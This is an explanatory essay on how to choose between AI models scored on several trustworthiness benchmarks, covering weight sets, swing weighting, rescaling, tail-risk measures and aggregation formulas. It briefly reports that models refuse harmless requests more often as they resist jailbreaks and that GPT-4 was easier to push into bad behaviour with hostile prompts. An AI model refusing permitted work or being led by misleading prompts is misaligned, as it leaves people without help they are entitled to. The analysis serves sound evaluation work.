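# Choosing between AI systems when it is unclear which harms matter most

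## The decision and why the weights are hard to fix

Choosing between AI systems on several measures of trustworthiness is a problem in multicriteria decision making, the part of decision theory that compares options on more than one quality. An evaluator, such as a hospital or a government agency, has a shortlist of models, each with separate scores for toxic output, leaks of private data, unfair treatment of different groups, and so on. Usually no model scores best on every measure, so the choice depends on how much each kind of failure matters. Most evaluators can say something about that, but few can put exact numbers on it. Several methods exist for choosing without exact numbers, and they do not always lead to the same choice.

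### A table of scores

*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) scored eight language models on eight aspects of trustworthiness. *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (Steinle, 2025) used those scores to test a way of choosing between the models. The table gives Steinle's figures for three of the models: the March 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the smallest chat version of Meta's Llama-2. Scores run from 0 to 100 and higher is always better, so a high toxicity score means little toxic output.

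| Criterion | What a high score means | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | The model rarely writes toxic text | 47.0 | 41.0 | 80.0 |
| Stereotype bias | It rarely agrees with stereotypes about social groups | 87.0 | 77.0 | 97.6 |
| Adversarial robustness | It still answers correctly when an attacker rewords the input | 56.7 | 64.0 | 51.0 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | It copes with unusual styles and with questions about events after its training | 73.6 | 87.6 | 75.7 |
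| Robustness to adversarial demonstrations | Misleading examples in the prompt do not throw it off | 81.3 | 77.9 | 55.5 |
| Privacy | It rarely reveals personal data | 70.1 | 66.1 | 97.4 |
| Machine ethics | It recognises wrongdoing, even under prompts meant to confuse it | 86.4 | 76.6 | 40.6 |
| Fairness | Its predictions differ little between demographic groups | 77.6 | 63.7 | 100.0 |

Of the three models, Llama-2 scores best on toxicity, stereotype bias, privacy and fairness. GPT-4 leads on adversarial and out-of-distribution robustness, and GPT-3.5 leads on adversarial demonstrations and machine ethics. Wang and colleagues found GPT-4 easier than GPT-3.5 to push into bad behaviour with hostile prompts, and they suggest this is because GPT-4 follows instructions more precisely, including misleading ones. That may explain some of these differences.

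These models are long out of date and appear here only because Steinle tested the method on them, but the problem is current. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran 46 tests on more than 120 models. GPT-5 came first overall, yet its privacy score was 21.7 points below its predecessor's. The researchers then re-ranked the models under six profiles of stakeholder priorities and under 10,000 random sets of weights. Models mostly stayed in the same broad tier, but the order within a tier changed with the priorities. A serious shortlist will tend to come from a single tier, where the ranking is least stable.

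An evaluator doesn't need weights to drop a model that does worse than a rival on every criterion. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) reports a consensus among decision theorists on this principle, known as dominance, and says the real difficulty is choosing among the options that remain. In the DecodingTrust scores, Steinle found that dominance removes only one of the eight models, Alpaca.

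### Weights and weighted scores

A *criterion* is one kind of failure or quality on which every model has a score. A *weight* is the importance that the evaluator gives to a full step on one criterion's scale, which presupposes that the evaluator has put the scales on a comparable footing. Weights are never negative and they sum to 1. A model's *weighted score* is the sum, over all criteria, of weight times score. For a model m and a list of weights w, that is

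S(m, w) = w₁x₁(m) + w₂x₂(m) + … + w₈x₈(m),

where x₁(m) is the model's score on the first criterion and w₁ is the weight of that criterion. *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (2023) uses the same formula. It describes the weighted sum as the simplest model in the field, popular for that very reason, and adds that an evaluator cannot apply it without a weight for every criterion.

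A weight vector lists the weight of every criterion. The set of all possible weight vectors is a geometric figure called a simplex. With two criteria, the simplex is a line segment, since fixing one weight fixes the other. With three it is a triangle, and with eight it is a seven-dimensional figure with eight corners. At each corner one criterion has all the weight, and at the centre all the weights are equal.

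Steinle works through three points in this figure, each a set of weights on the eight criteria. The robustness focus puts 20% on each of the three robustness criteria and 8% on each of the other five. The toxicity focus puts 30% on toxicity and 10% on each of the other seven. The third set weights all eight equally.

| Weight vector | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness focus | 71.8 | **71.9** | 69.7 |
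| Toxicity focus | 67.4 | 63.6 | **75.8** |
| Equal weights | 72.5 | 69.2 | **74.7** |

The last row shows the plain averages of the score table. Steinle's totals for that row are higher (77.7 for Llama-2, 75.4 for GPT-3.5 and 72.0 for GPT-4) because the paper rounds each 12.5% weight up to 13%, so the eight weights add up to 104%. The rounding does not change the order of the models. Elsewhere the paper gives Llama-2's average as 71.5, which does not follow from the score table.

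So the winner changes with the weights. Under the robustness focus, GPT-4 beats GPT-3.5 by only about a tenth of a point. Under equal weights, Llama-2 leads GPT-3.5 by 2.3 points, but this lead is also sensitive to the weights because the two systems differ much more on individual criteria. Llama-2 is 33 points ahead on toxicity and 27 ahead on privacy, but 46 behind on machine ethics. If the evaluator raises the weight of machine ethics from 12.5% to more than about 17% and shares the rest equally among the other seven criteria, GPT-3.5 takes first place. An evaluator who prefers Llama-2 because it leads under equal weights is therefore relying on that small difference in weight.

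### Why evaluators cannot simply state the weights

Few people could defend such a fine distinction. Steinle notes that precise preferences are often extremely hard to elicit, even from experts in the field. Recent studies of how people judge AI harms suggest that an evaluator who asked a panel to weight the DecodingTrust criteria would have the same difficulty, though this evidence is indirect because none of the studies asked for those weights.

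The panel would probably disagree most where the stakes are highest. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), experts rated the safety of AI responses to mental-health cases. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, with mean absolute deviations of 0.598 and 0.566 points on the rating scale. They disagreed least about attention deficit disorder (0.461), where guidelines are also less prescriptive. The difference between suicide and attention deficit disorder is modest but unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.022). The study offers a more plausible explanation, that clinicians differ in how much risk they tolerate and in how directive they think an AI response should be.

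A larger panel would not necessarily help. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) collected judgments of harm on prompts they had chosen because people disagree about them. Raters' traits, such as their education and their own experience of toxicity, helped explain the disagreement in combination with the content of the prompt. More raters of the same kinds would give a more accurate measure of such disagreement but would not remove it.

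Different kinds of harm are also hard to compare, and putting them on one scale already means weighting them. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI in a Delphi study, a procedure in which experts give ratings anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise. The top level of the severity scale, "catastrophic", had to cover every kind of harm, so it treated more than a million deaths, financial losses above 100 billion dollars and a global collapse of democracy as equally severe. The researchers concede that these anchors might not be equivalent, and that lasting authoritarian rule might belong nearer to 100 million deaths.

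Even with the scale settled, the order of priorities can depend on whether one compares mean severity or the chance of catastrophic harm. In the same study, dangerous AI capabilities and competition between developers tied for the highest mean severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm within five years and competition 16.6%. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this gap is weak grounds for ranking one above the other, but someone who worries mainly about the worst outcomes still has a reason to distinguish between risks with the same mean severity.

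### Treating weights like probabilities

Decision theorists have long studied a problem with the same structure, called decision under uncertainty, in which a person must choose an action without knowing which of several possible states of the world is the real one. Each action has a payoff in each state. If the person has a probability for every state, the standard advice is to multiply each action's payoffs by the probabilities, add them up and take the action with the highest total. A weighted score is the same calculation, with models as the actions, criteria as the states, scores as the payoffs and weights as the probabilities.

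*Decision-making with Sugeno integrals*, by Couceiro, Dubois and colleagues, matches criteria to the states in a decision under uncertainty, and importance weights to the measure of uncertainty. *Relating decision under uncertainty and multicriteria decision making models* matches the "sure-thing principle" of decision under uncertainty to a condition on criteria called mutual preferential independence. According to the sure-thing principle, if two actions have the same payoff in some state, the size of that payoff should not affect the choice between them. Likewise, if two AI models have the same fairness score, their ranking should not depend on whether that score is 100 or 60. Weighted scores always satisfy this condition, so an evaluator whose priorities violate it, such as one who cares about toxicity only when privacy is already good, needs a different formula.

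The correspondence is useful because probabilities can be vague too, and theorists have worked out rules for that case. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, gives the example of a coin whose probability of heads lies somewhere between 28% and 70%. The available bets include one that pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails, one that pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, and a more cautious one that pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. Betting on tails has the highest expected payoff if the probability of heads is below 40%, the cautious bet is best between 40% and two thirds, and betting on heads is best above two thirds. Someone who knows only the range cannot tell which bet has the highest expected payoff, and picking one probability from the range would be arbitrary.

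The same thing happens with the DecodingTrust scores. If the three robustness criteria split a fraction of the weight equally and the other five share the rest, Llama-2 has the highest weighted score as long as robustness gets less than about 49% of the weight. GPT-3.5 wins between about 49% and 59%, although it comes first under none of Steinle's three vectors. GPT-4 wins above 59%, and the robustness focus is barely above that, at 60%. An evaluator who can say only that robustness deserves between 40% and 65% of the weight is in the same position as the person with the coin.

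Theorists describe vague probabilities with a *credal set*, a convex set of probability distributions, meaning that any mixture of two members is also a member. Similarly, a *weight set* contains every weight vector the evaluator is unwilling to rule out. Rules that compare options across a credal set use only the payoffs and the permitted probabilities, so if the weight set is convex, they apply unchanged to scores and permitted weights.

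### Where the likeness stops

Unlike a probability, a weight expresses what the evaluator values, so no set of observations requires the evaluator to change it. Someone who gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, by contrast, has a reason to reconsider after seeing it land tails sixty times in a hundred tosses.

*Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* (Sahlin, Troffaes and Edsman, 2021) examines what to do about an invasive crayfish in Sweden that might have survived the winter. The paper uses a set of probabilities for the crayfish's survival, because of what it calls severe uncertainty, and a convex set of weights for four criteria, including cost and harm to other species, because of what it calls value ambiguity. When trial fishing found no crayfish, Sahlin and colleagues updated every probability in the set by the usual rules. The weights came from asking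 an expert to compare outcomes, so the fishing result didn't change them. An evaluator who trusts the DecodingTrust scores but not any particular weights has only value ambiguity.

In practice, weights often depend partly on beliefs about the world. A hospital may give privacy a high weight partly because it expects patients to type their medical histories into the system. If it later finds from usage logs that they hardly ever do, it should reconsider that weight. Relatedly, Saeri and colleagues observe that the same technical failure can be negligible in one sector and catastrophic in another. Evidence can settle how often a failure would occur and whom it would hurt, but the hospital must still make a value judgment about how many toxic replies are as bad as one leaked medical record.

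Criteria also differ from possible states of the world because they all apply at once, while only one state turns out to be real. A gambler eventually learns whether a bet was good. A hospital that deploys Llama-2 gets both its strong privacy and its weak machine ethics, and nothing that happens afterwards will reveal the true weights. A worst-case rule for weights therefore protects the evaluator against having had the wrong priorities, or against objections from people with other priorities, but not against bad luck.

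### Four approaches and two weight sets

Four families of methods deal with such weights. *Sampling over weights* draws many weight vectors at random and counts how often each model comes first. *Robust Bayesian analysis* starts with a probability distribution over the weights, called a prior, and checks whether other reasonable priors lead to the same choice. *Credal-set methods* assume no distribution over the weights and compare models across the whole weight set, either keeping every model that remains defensible or taking the one whose lowest weighted score is highest. *Minimax regret* picks the model whose largest possible shortfall from the best available model is smallest. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* points out that maximising the lowest score and minimising the largest shortfall, which people sometimes confuse, lead to the same choice only in special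 cases.

The answers also depend on the weight set, and the worked example uses two. The wider set is the whole simplex, which allows any weights. It suits an evaluator who will rule nothing out, and it includes the corners, where a single criterion has all the weight. The narrower set, the *30% cap*, allows no criterion a weight above 0.30. At least four criteria must then have some weight, because three could supply at most 90% of the total. The 30% figure is an illustrative assumption, and a real evaluator would have to justify it. All three of Steinle's weight vectors satisfy the cap, though the toxicity focus only just does, so the cap alone does not settle the choice between GPT-4 and Llama-2.

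## Building a score table in which weights have a meaning

A weight reflects how much it matters to move from the bottom of a criterion's scale to the top, so it has no meaning until the evaluator fixes both ends. On the raw DecodingTrust scale, fairness runs from 0 to 100, but the lowest fairness score among the eight models is 63.7. An evaluator who weights fairness on that scale is therefore valuing a range in which most of the scores are below those of any model being compared.

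### Swing weights

Swing weighting sets weights that take these ranges into account. The evaluator imagines a model at the worst level on every criterion and picks the criterion they would most like to move from worst to best. That move, or swing, gets 100 points. The evaluator rates every other swing against it, then divides each swing's points by the total. If the swing on privacy gets 100 points, toxicity 80 and fairness 20, the weights are 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10.

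The answers can differ greatly from what the same person would say if asked how important fairness is. Someone may consider fairness essential in a medical system and still give it a small weight because the available models barely differ on it. The usual mistake is to judge importance in the abstract and then apply those weights to whatever scale the scores use.

The same weights can imply different trade-offs when the scales differ. Saint-Hilary, Robert and colleagues (2019), in *A novel measure of drug benefit–risk assessment based on Scale Loss Score*, analysed the antibiotic telithromycin as a treatment for pneumonia and for sinusitis. In both cases, the cure rate had a weight of 30% and cardiac side effects had 15%. For pneumonia, the cure scale ran from 40% to 100% of patients, and the cardiac scale from 10% of patients harmed to none. For sinusitis, the scales ran from 71% to 86%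 and from 1% to none. One extra percentage point of cardiac harm therefore cancels out 3 points of cure rate in pneumonia but 7.5 points in sinusitis. Doctors may well want to accept less harm when treating sinusitis, but nobody could tell from the weights that the analysis assumes this.

### Rescaling the DecodingTrust scores

To use swing weights, the evaluator rescales every criterion so that the worst level is 0 and the best is 1:

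u = (score − worst) / (best − worst).

If each scale runs from 0 for the worst score among the eight DecodingTrust models to 1 for the best, GPT-4's fairness score of 63.7 becomes 0, GPT-3.5's 77.6 becomes 0.38 and Llama-2's 100 becomes 1. Machine ethics scores range from about 26 to 86.4, so Llama-2's 40.6 becomes 0.24.

A full step on fairness now covers 36 raw points, and a full step on machine ethics covers 60. Equal weights on the new scale therefore make a raw point of fairness worth about 1.7 times as much as a raw point of machine ethics. To keep the old trade-offs, an evaluator has to multiply each old weight by the range of its criterion and divide by the sum of these products. If these were the only two criteria, equal weights on the raw scores would become 38% on fairness and 62% on machine ethics. This conversion keeps the models in the same order, which can change if the evaluator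 reuses the old weights on the new scale. The 30% cap has the same problem, because it allows different trade-offs when applied to raw weights than when applied to swing weights.

Rescaling can matter even when the evaluator allows any weights and so has none to convert. For example, it affects a model's *maximum regret*, the shortfall that minimax regret minimizes. When any weights are allowed, maximum regret is the model's largest gap on a single criterion.

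| Maximum regret, any weights allowed | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 33.0 (toxicity) | 39.0 (toxicity) | 45.8 (machine ethics) |
| Rescaled scores | 0.62 (fairness) | 1.00 (fairness) | 0.76 (machine ethics) |

GPT-3.5 has the lowest maximum regret on both scales, but rescaling moves GPT-4 from second to third. GPT-4's 36-point gap on fairness is smaller than its 39-point gap on toxicity, but it spans the full range of fairness scores, so rescaling makes it the largest possible gap. Rescaling does not change which models come first under at least one set of weights.

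Neither scale is neutral, because using raw scores assumes that a point is equally large on every criterion, and rescaling assumes that every observed range is equally large. The observed range also depends on which models are on the list. If the evaluator cut the list to the three models in the table and rescaled again, each would be the worst on at least one criterion, and all three would have a maximum regret of 1.00.

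A better approach is to choose the end points before looking at the scores. *Including Quantitative Benefit‐Risk Assessment in Seamless Phase 2/3 Designs With Dose Selection* does this for drug trials by setting the ends of each scale at the lowest and highest values that could plausibly occur and counting anything beyond them as 0 or 1. An evaluator of AI models could set the ends at the worst and best performance that seems realistic for the intended use, then ask the swing questions about those levels.

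### Benchmark percentages and expected harm

Even on a well-chosen scale, a ten-point difference in privacy may represent a very different amount of harm from a ten-point difference in toxicity. Suppose a hospital expects 100,000 conversations a month, of which 10,000 will contain personal data and 100 will invite a toxic reply. If the systems failed at exactly the same rates in use as on the benchmarks, a ten-point difference would mean 1,000 more leaks a month for privacy and 10 more toxic replies for toxicity. The hospital would then only have to judge how bad a leak is compared with a toxic reply.

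Failure rates on benchmarks seldom match those in actual use. Many tests use prompts designed to cause failures, and some scores are not failure rates at all. For one of their fairness tests, Deniz and colleagues measure how strongly a model's predictions are associated with demographic attributes and subtract the result from 1. For a test of privacy judgment, they rescale the correlation between the model's ratings and people's ratings from the range −1 to 1 to the range 0 to 1, so a model whose ratings did not correlate with people's would score 0.5. No simple calculation converts either score into a number of people harmed.

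Where usage data exist, it makes sense to estimate expected harm at least for the criteria that most affect the choice. Without such data, the evaluator has to keep the benchmark percentages and, when asking the swing questions, describe concretely what the two ends of each scale would mean in use.

### Criteria that overlap

Equal weights give DecodingTrust's three robustness criteria 37.5% of the total weight, whereas an evaluator who sees robustness as one of six equal concerns would give it about 17%. Steinle combined the three to compare DecodingTrust with a benchmark that has a single robustness criterion. Averaging them into one criterion and weighting the resulting six equally gives Llama-2 a score of 79.4, GPT-3.5 73.1 and GPT-4 66.8. This change in weighting widens Llama-2's lead over GPT-3.5 from 2.3 points to 6.3.

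Whether this corrects a double count depends on what the criteria measure. The three robustness scores do not all rank the models in the same order, since GPT-4 leads on two and GPT-3.5 on the third. They may well describe different failures, each deserving some weight. The safest procedure is to weight the broad concerns first and then divide each weight among its parts, so that the number of tests in a benchmark does not accidentally determine how much a concern counts.

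Correlations between scores can help to find possible overlaps. Deniz and colleagues group the aiXamine tests into nine "services", which serve as criteria:

- Hallucination, code security and safety alignment (refusing harmful requests) concern ordinary use, as does over-refusal, where a high score means that the model rarely turns down harmless requests.
- Adversarial robustness, out-of-distribution robustness and jailbreak robustness concern performance under stress. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training.
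- Privacy, and fairness and bias, make up the rest.

Across the models, the correlation was 0.75 between adversarial and out-of-distribution robustness, and 0.73 between hallucination and code security. Correlations this high are a reason to check for double counting, but they are not proof of it, because a capable model may avoid several distinct failures at once.

Other criteria are negatively correlated. The over-refusal score correlated at −0.39 with jailbreak robustness and −0.22 with safety alignment, so models that resist misuse tend to turn down more harmless requests. The second correlation is only just distinguishable from zero, and the model listed as GPT-5 scored well on both jailbreak robustness (90.2) and over-refusal (87.9). Still, a table with no criterion for needless refusals, such as DecodingTrust's, favours overcautious models.

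Privacy was nearly independent of most other criteria. Its correlations had an average size of 0.13, and six of the eight were indistinguishable from zero. The exception was a correlation of 0.38 with safety alignment, which fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that standard safety training does not address privacy. Still, none of the other scores is a good substitute for measuring privacy directly.

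### How six sets of priorities change a ranking

aiXamine has six stakeholder profiles, each a set of weights for one kind of use. The profiles give the following results for the 15 models with the highest unweighted averages.

| Profile | What it emphasises | First | Second | Rank of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Nothing in particular | GPT-5 (81.8) | Gemini 3 (80.6) | 7 |
| Healthcare | Hallucination, privacy, safety | Claude-4.5 (81.6) | GPT-5 (81.2) | 3 |
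| Code assistant | Code security, adversarial and jailbreak robustness | GPT-5 (82.2) | Claude-4.5 (79.8) | 14 |
| Customer chatbot | Fairness, over-refusal, out-of-distribution robustness | Gemini 3 (83.5) | GPT-5 (82.1) | 5 |
| Content moderator | Safety alignment, jailbreak robustness, over-refusal | GPT-5 (86.0) | Claude-4.5 (85.4) | 12 |
| Research | Privacy, fairness, factual accuracy | GPT-4o (80.3) | Gemini 3 (78.2) | 1 |

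Four models come first, depending on the weight profile. On average, switching from one profile to another reverses the order of 27% of the pairs of models. GPT-4o's rank changes the most, because it has the highest privacy score (91.1) but a low score on jailbreak robustness (51.4). GPT-5 never falls below third place, which is a stronger argument for it than its lead under uniform weights.

In the table, "GPT-5" is GPT-5 mini, "Claude-4.5" is Claude Haiku 4.5 and "Gemini 3" is a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, all smaller versions in their families. GPT-4o is the full model, so the 21.7-point fall in privacy from GPT-4o to "GPT-5" is weak evidence of how privacy changed between generations.

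The profiles also apply their weights to raw scores, so measures on which the models differ widely have more influence on the ranking than their weights suggest. Swing weighting is meant to prevent this. Among the top 20 models, jailbreak robustness runs from 47.4 to 99.5, while out-of-distribution robustness runs only from 82.4 to 91.6. Under uniform weights, the swing on jailbreak robustness therefore counts nearly six times as much as the swing on out-of-distribution robustness. The chatbot profile emphasises out-of-distribution robustness, but this has little effect on the ranking because the models hardly differ on it.

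### Averages that hide rare, severe failures

A model that is slightly flawed everywhere can have the same average score across prompts as one that is nearly always fine but occasionally terrible. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) proposed comparing whole distributions of scores instead. One model beats another if, for every percentage p, the average score of its worst p per cent of answers is at least as high as the other's. Statisticians call this second-order stochastic dominance. Few models pass this strict test exactly, so the method ranks them by how far they violate it.

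To combine several metrics, the method converts each answer's score on each metric to a percentile among all the models' answers, then takes a weighted product of the percentiles. This makes metrics with different ranges comparable, but it discards the size of the gaps between answers. Win rate, a common leaderboard measure, is how often a model beats its rivals, so it counts a narrow defeat the same as a disastrous one. In a test of 12 models on instruction following, an older model called Flan-T5 came sixth by win rate but close to last under the methods that used the whole distribution of scores.

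A more recent method measures the tail directly. Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, gave 901 socially sensitive prompts to 11 models. Three other language-model judges, which did not know which model had written an answer, rated it for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information. For each prompt the method combines the four harm ratings h, each between 0 and 1, into a total

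L = −[log(1 − h₁) + log(1 − h₂) + log(1 − h₃) + log(1 − h₄)],

which rises steeply as any rating approaches 1. The main score is the average of L over the worst 5% of prompts, about 45 of them.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest tail score, 1.69, and the largest Llama model the highest, 8.40. Ranking the models by tail score instead of average risk changes the order of only one pair. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly lower average than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.449 against 0.463) but a worse tail (3.78 against 3.50). Every pair that differs twofold in the tail in the overall results also differs at least 2.8-fold in the average, so those results do not show the pattern Abhishek and colleagues describe, in which models with similar average risk differ more than twofold in the tail. The average alone would have ranked these models adequately, but an evaluator could not have known that without checking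 the tail.

SHARP used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges while also testing them, and a low score may reflect refusals as well as good answers. The ratings do not estimate how often harm would occur in real use. Abhishek and colleagues recommend using them to exclude models whose tail score exceeds a chosen tolerance. A tolerance of 4.0, for instance, would leave five of the 11 models. An evaluator who prefers a weighted score can include the tail score as a separate criterion, taking care not to count the same failures again through the average.

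### Sampling error

Every score is also an estimate from a limited number of prompts. If a model passes half of 100 prompts, the standard error of its score is 5 points, and with 1,000 prompts it is still 1.6. GPT-4's lead of a tenth of a point over GPT-3.5 under the robustness focus is far too small to act on, even if the evaluator is sure of the weights.

The bootstrap is a common way to measure this uncertainty. It repeatedly draws a new set of prompts at random from the original set, allowing duplicates, and recalculates the scores each time. Nitsure and colleagues used 1,000 rounds and applied a stricter standard of significance to each comparison because they were comparing so many pairs of models. Abhishek and colleagues could clearly separate many pairs but not some that were closely ranked, so they advise sorting models into risk tiers. Tail scores need such checks more than averages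 do because they are based on few prompts.

Rescaling a measurement to a narrow range magnifies its error. In the telithromycin data for sinusitis, about 1.3% of patients had visual side effects, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 2.0%. On a scale where 2% scores 0 and 0% scores 1, that became a score of 0.36 with an interval from 0.02 to 0.63. If the models on a shortlist differ on a criterion mainly by chance, stretching their scores to fill the range from 0 to 1 makes the noise look like large differences.

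### When a weighted sum is the wrong formula

So far the weights have gone into a weighted sum, which lets a strong score on one criterion make up for a weak score on another at a fixed rate, however weak that score gets. Saint-Hilary and colleagues show the consequences with two imaginary drugs, giving benefit a weight of 25% and safety 75%. The first drug cures nobody and harms 9% of patients, while the second cures 30% and harms 20%. The first scores higher, by 0.6825 to 0.6750. With other figures, a drug that harms every patient can score higher than its alternative.

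Their alternative is the *Scale Loss Score*. For criteria rescaled to values u between 0 (unacceptable) and 1 (ideal), it is

(1/u₁)^w₁ + (1/u₂)^w₂ + …,

and lower is better. As any u approaches 0 its term grows without limit, so nothing else can make up for an unacceptable result. The exchange rate also changes along the way: the score tolerates more extra risk for a gain in benefit when the benefit is small than when it is already large.

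To compare the two formulas, Saint-Hilary and colleagues simulated trials of two drugs with 100 patients each. They ran 2,500 trials for each of 729 combinations of benefit and risk, and counted a drug as recommended when its probability of being better exceeded 80%. The formulas gave the same recommendation whenever one drug was clearly better on both benefit and risk, but differed at the extremes. When one drug helped 10% of patients and harmed 10%, and the other helped 20% and harmed 30%, the weighted sum recommended the first in 70% of trials and the Scale Loss Score recommended it in none. The Scale Loss Score favored the safer drug in half of the scenarios and the less safe one in the other half, so it is not simply more cautious.

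*A comparison of various aggregation functions in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Menzies, Saint-Hilary and Mozgunov, 2022) repeated the exercise with two more formulas. One was a weighted product, u₁^w₁ × u₂^w₂ × …, which also falls to zero if any criterion does but penalises low values less severely. The other was a mixture of sum and product, which behaved much like the sum. In one case, a drug that helped half of patients and harmed half was compared with one that helped 20% and harmed 10%. The first drug was recommended in 2% of trials using the sum, 8% using the mixture, 70% using the product and 90% using the Scale Loss Score.

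Whether 2% or 90% is the better answer depends on values. The case for the penalty rests on the premise that a drug with very little benefit is not worth having. Saint-Hilary and colleagues admit that this premise can fail. Their score rules out giving no treatment because it has no benefit, even though no treatment may be better than a drug that does more harm than good. The penalised formulas are also poor at telling bad options apart. When both drugs harmed 90% of patients and one helped 90% while the other helped 80%, using the sum led to a recommendation of the better drug in 75% of trials, compared with 27% for the product and 23% for the Scale Loss Score. Menzies and colleagues reply that nobody should recommend either drug.

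The telithromycin case gives the new Scale Loss Score modest support. For sinusitis, the weighted sum gave a 71% probability that the drug was better than its comparators, and the Scale Loss Score gave 55%. The US Food and Drug Administration had withdrawn its approval for that use after reports of serious side effects. The lower probability is more consistent with the regulator's concerns, but it still slightly favours the drug.

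The same formulas give the following results for the DecodingTrust models when all weights are equal and a raw score of 0 counts as unacceptable and 100 as ideal.

| Formula | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (higher is better) | 72.5 | 69.2 | **74.7** |
| Weighted product (higher is better) | 71.1 | 67.8 | **71.2** |
| Scale Loss Score (lower is better) | **8.351** | 8.402 | 8.353 |

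Llama-2's lead nearly vanishes under the product, and GPT-3.5 moves slightly ahead under the Scale Loss Score, because Llama-2's 40.6 on machine ethics now counts more against it. The result depends heavily on the level that counts as unacceptable. If the evaluator set that level at 40 for machine ethics, Llama-2 would be barely above it, and its loss would rise to 9.01, compared with 8.37 for GPT-3.5.

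That level has to come from a judgment about harm. If the evaluator rescaled the scores between the worst and best of the eight models, GPT-4 would get 0 on fairness because its score of 63.7 is the lowest, and both penalised formulas would reject it outright. An evaluator who knows which levels are intolerable can also set them as hard limits, drop the models that breach them and use the weighted sum for the rest.

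## Writing down what is and is not known about the weights

Once the scales are fixed, the evaluator still has to say something about the weights, even if only that some would be unreasonable. The best way to do this depends on why exact weights are missing. The evaluator may not know the right ones, the people consulted may disagree, or the values may conflict in a way that no single set of weights can resolve. These situations look alike to an outsider because nobody in them will commit to exact weights.

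### Ignorance, disagreement and value conflict

A hospital may be unable to say how much privacy should count against toxicity. Its board may have decided that each failure should count in proportion to the distress it causes patients, without knowing how much distress that is. The board's standard then determines the weights, but the hospital doesn't know what they are. People can be ignorant about moral questions too. *Normative Uncertainty* (MacAskill, 2014) gives the example of being unsure when to help distant strangers rather than one's own family.

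Disagreement is different, because each person may be certain. The privacy officer wants privacy to count three times as much as toxicity, and the head of psychiatry wants the reverse. In a value conflict, one person knows all the relevant facts and cares about both criteria, but still sees no reason to prefer one exchange rate between them to a similar one.

Real disagreements often mix facts and values. In their Delphi study of AI risks, Saeri and colleagues judged that experts' disagreement about who is vulnerable to a risk was largely factual, so better evidence could in principle resolve it. They judged that disagreement about who is responsible was largely about values, such as how much blame belongs to a remote cause of harm. An evaluator can separate the two kinds of disagreement on a panel by asking each member what evidence would change their mind.

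### Choosing before the values are balanced

In *Hard Choices*, the philosopher Isaac Levi (1986) rejected the common assumption that a rational person always has a single ranking of their values. People often have to choose before they have balanced their conflicting values, and the chapter *Choice and Foreknowledge* explains how they can still do so rationally. A person's commitments rule out some ways of evaluating the options, and the person should choose an option that ranks best under at least one of the permissible evaluations that remain. For an evaluator who uses weighted scores, the permissible evaluations are the weight set, and a model is E-admissible if it ranks best under at least one weighting in that set.

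Levi (2006) treats disagreement similarly in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*. In his example, two leaders must agree on a war policy but differ about the likely consequences. Levi recommends that each retreat, at least for the sake of argument, to a position that treats both views as permissible. This gives them a shared starting point for further inquiry and a basis for choosing if they run out of time.

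Levi also argues that every weighted average of the two views should be permissible, since an average preserves every comparison on which both parties agree. This makes the set convex. Suppose one adviser holds Steinle's robustness focus, which ranks GPT-4 first, and another holds the toxicity focus, which ranks Llama-2 first. If only those two weight vectors were permissible, GPT-3.5 would be ruled out. But GPT-3.5 comes first under any average that gives the toxicity focus between about 2% and 20% of the influence. At 10%, it scores 71.3, against 71.0 for GPT-4 and 70.3 for Llama-2. However, Levi shows that an option both parties place nearer the worst than the best never comes first under an average.

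The statisticians Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish found a difficulty with averaging when people differ about both facts and values. An evaluator would face it if the advisers disagreed about both how often each failure will happen and how bad it is. Levi responds by keeping beliefs and values in separate convex sets and considering every pairing of the two.

### Are the options vague, equal or "on a par"?

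Ruth Chang's paper, also called *Hard Choices*, gives a different explanation of why such choices are hard. It considers cases where each option is better in some respects and neither seems at least as good as the other overall. Chang argues that such choices can be hard even when no information is missing. Suppose someone who knows all the scores judges neither Llama-2 nor GPT-3.5 better overall. If the two were equally good, giving GPT-3.5 one extra point on fairness would make it better. Yet the same person could reasonably still think neither is better. Chang concludes that such options are *on a par*, which means they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good.

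A weight set reproduces this pattern, because after the extra point Llama-2 still leads under some permissible weights and GPT-3.5 under others. But Chang would not accept this as an explanation. Chang argues that if it were merely indeterminate which option to choose, it would always be rational to pick one arbitrarily, and the choice would not be hard. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) draws on Chang's earlier work but treats uncertainty about values in AI safety as a problem of vagueness, which seems closer to the view Chang rejects.

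Levi and Chang also give different advice. Levi lets the evaluator choose any admissible model, as far as expected value is concerned. Chang thinks a person can create a new reason to choose an option by committing to one of its features, such as strong privacy. Chang describes this as an act of an individual's will, so it is unclear whether a hospital could do it. The nearest equivalent may be a policy of putting privacy first.

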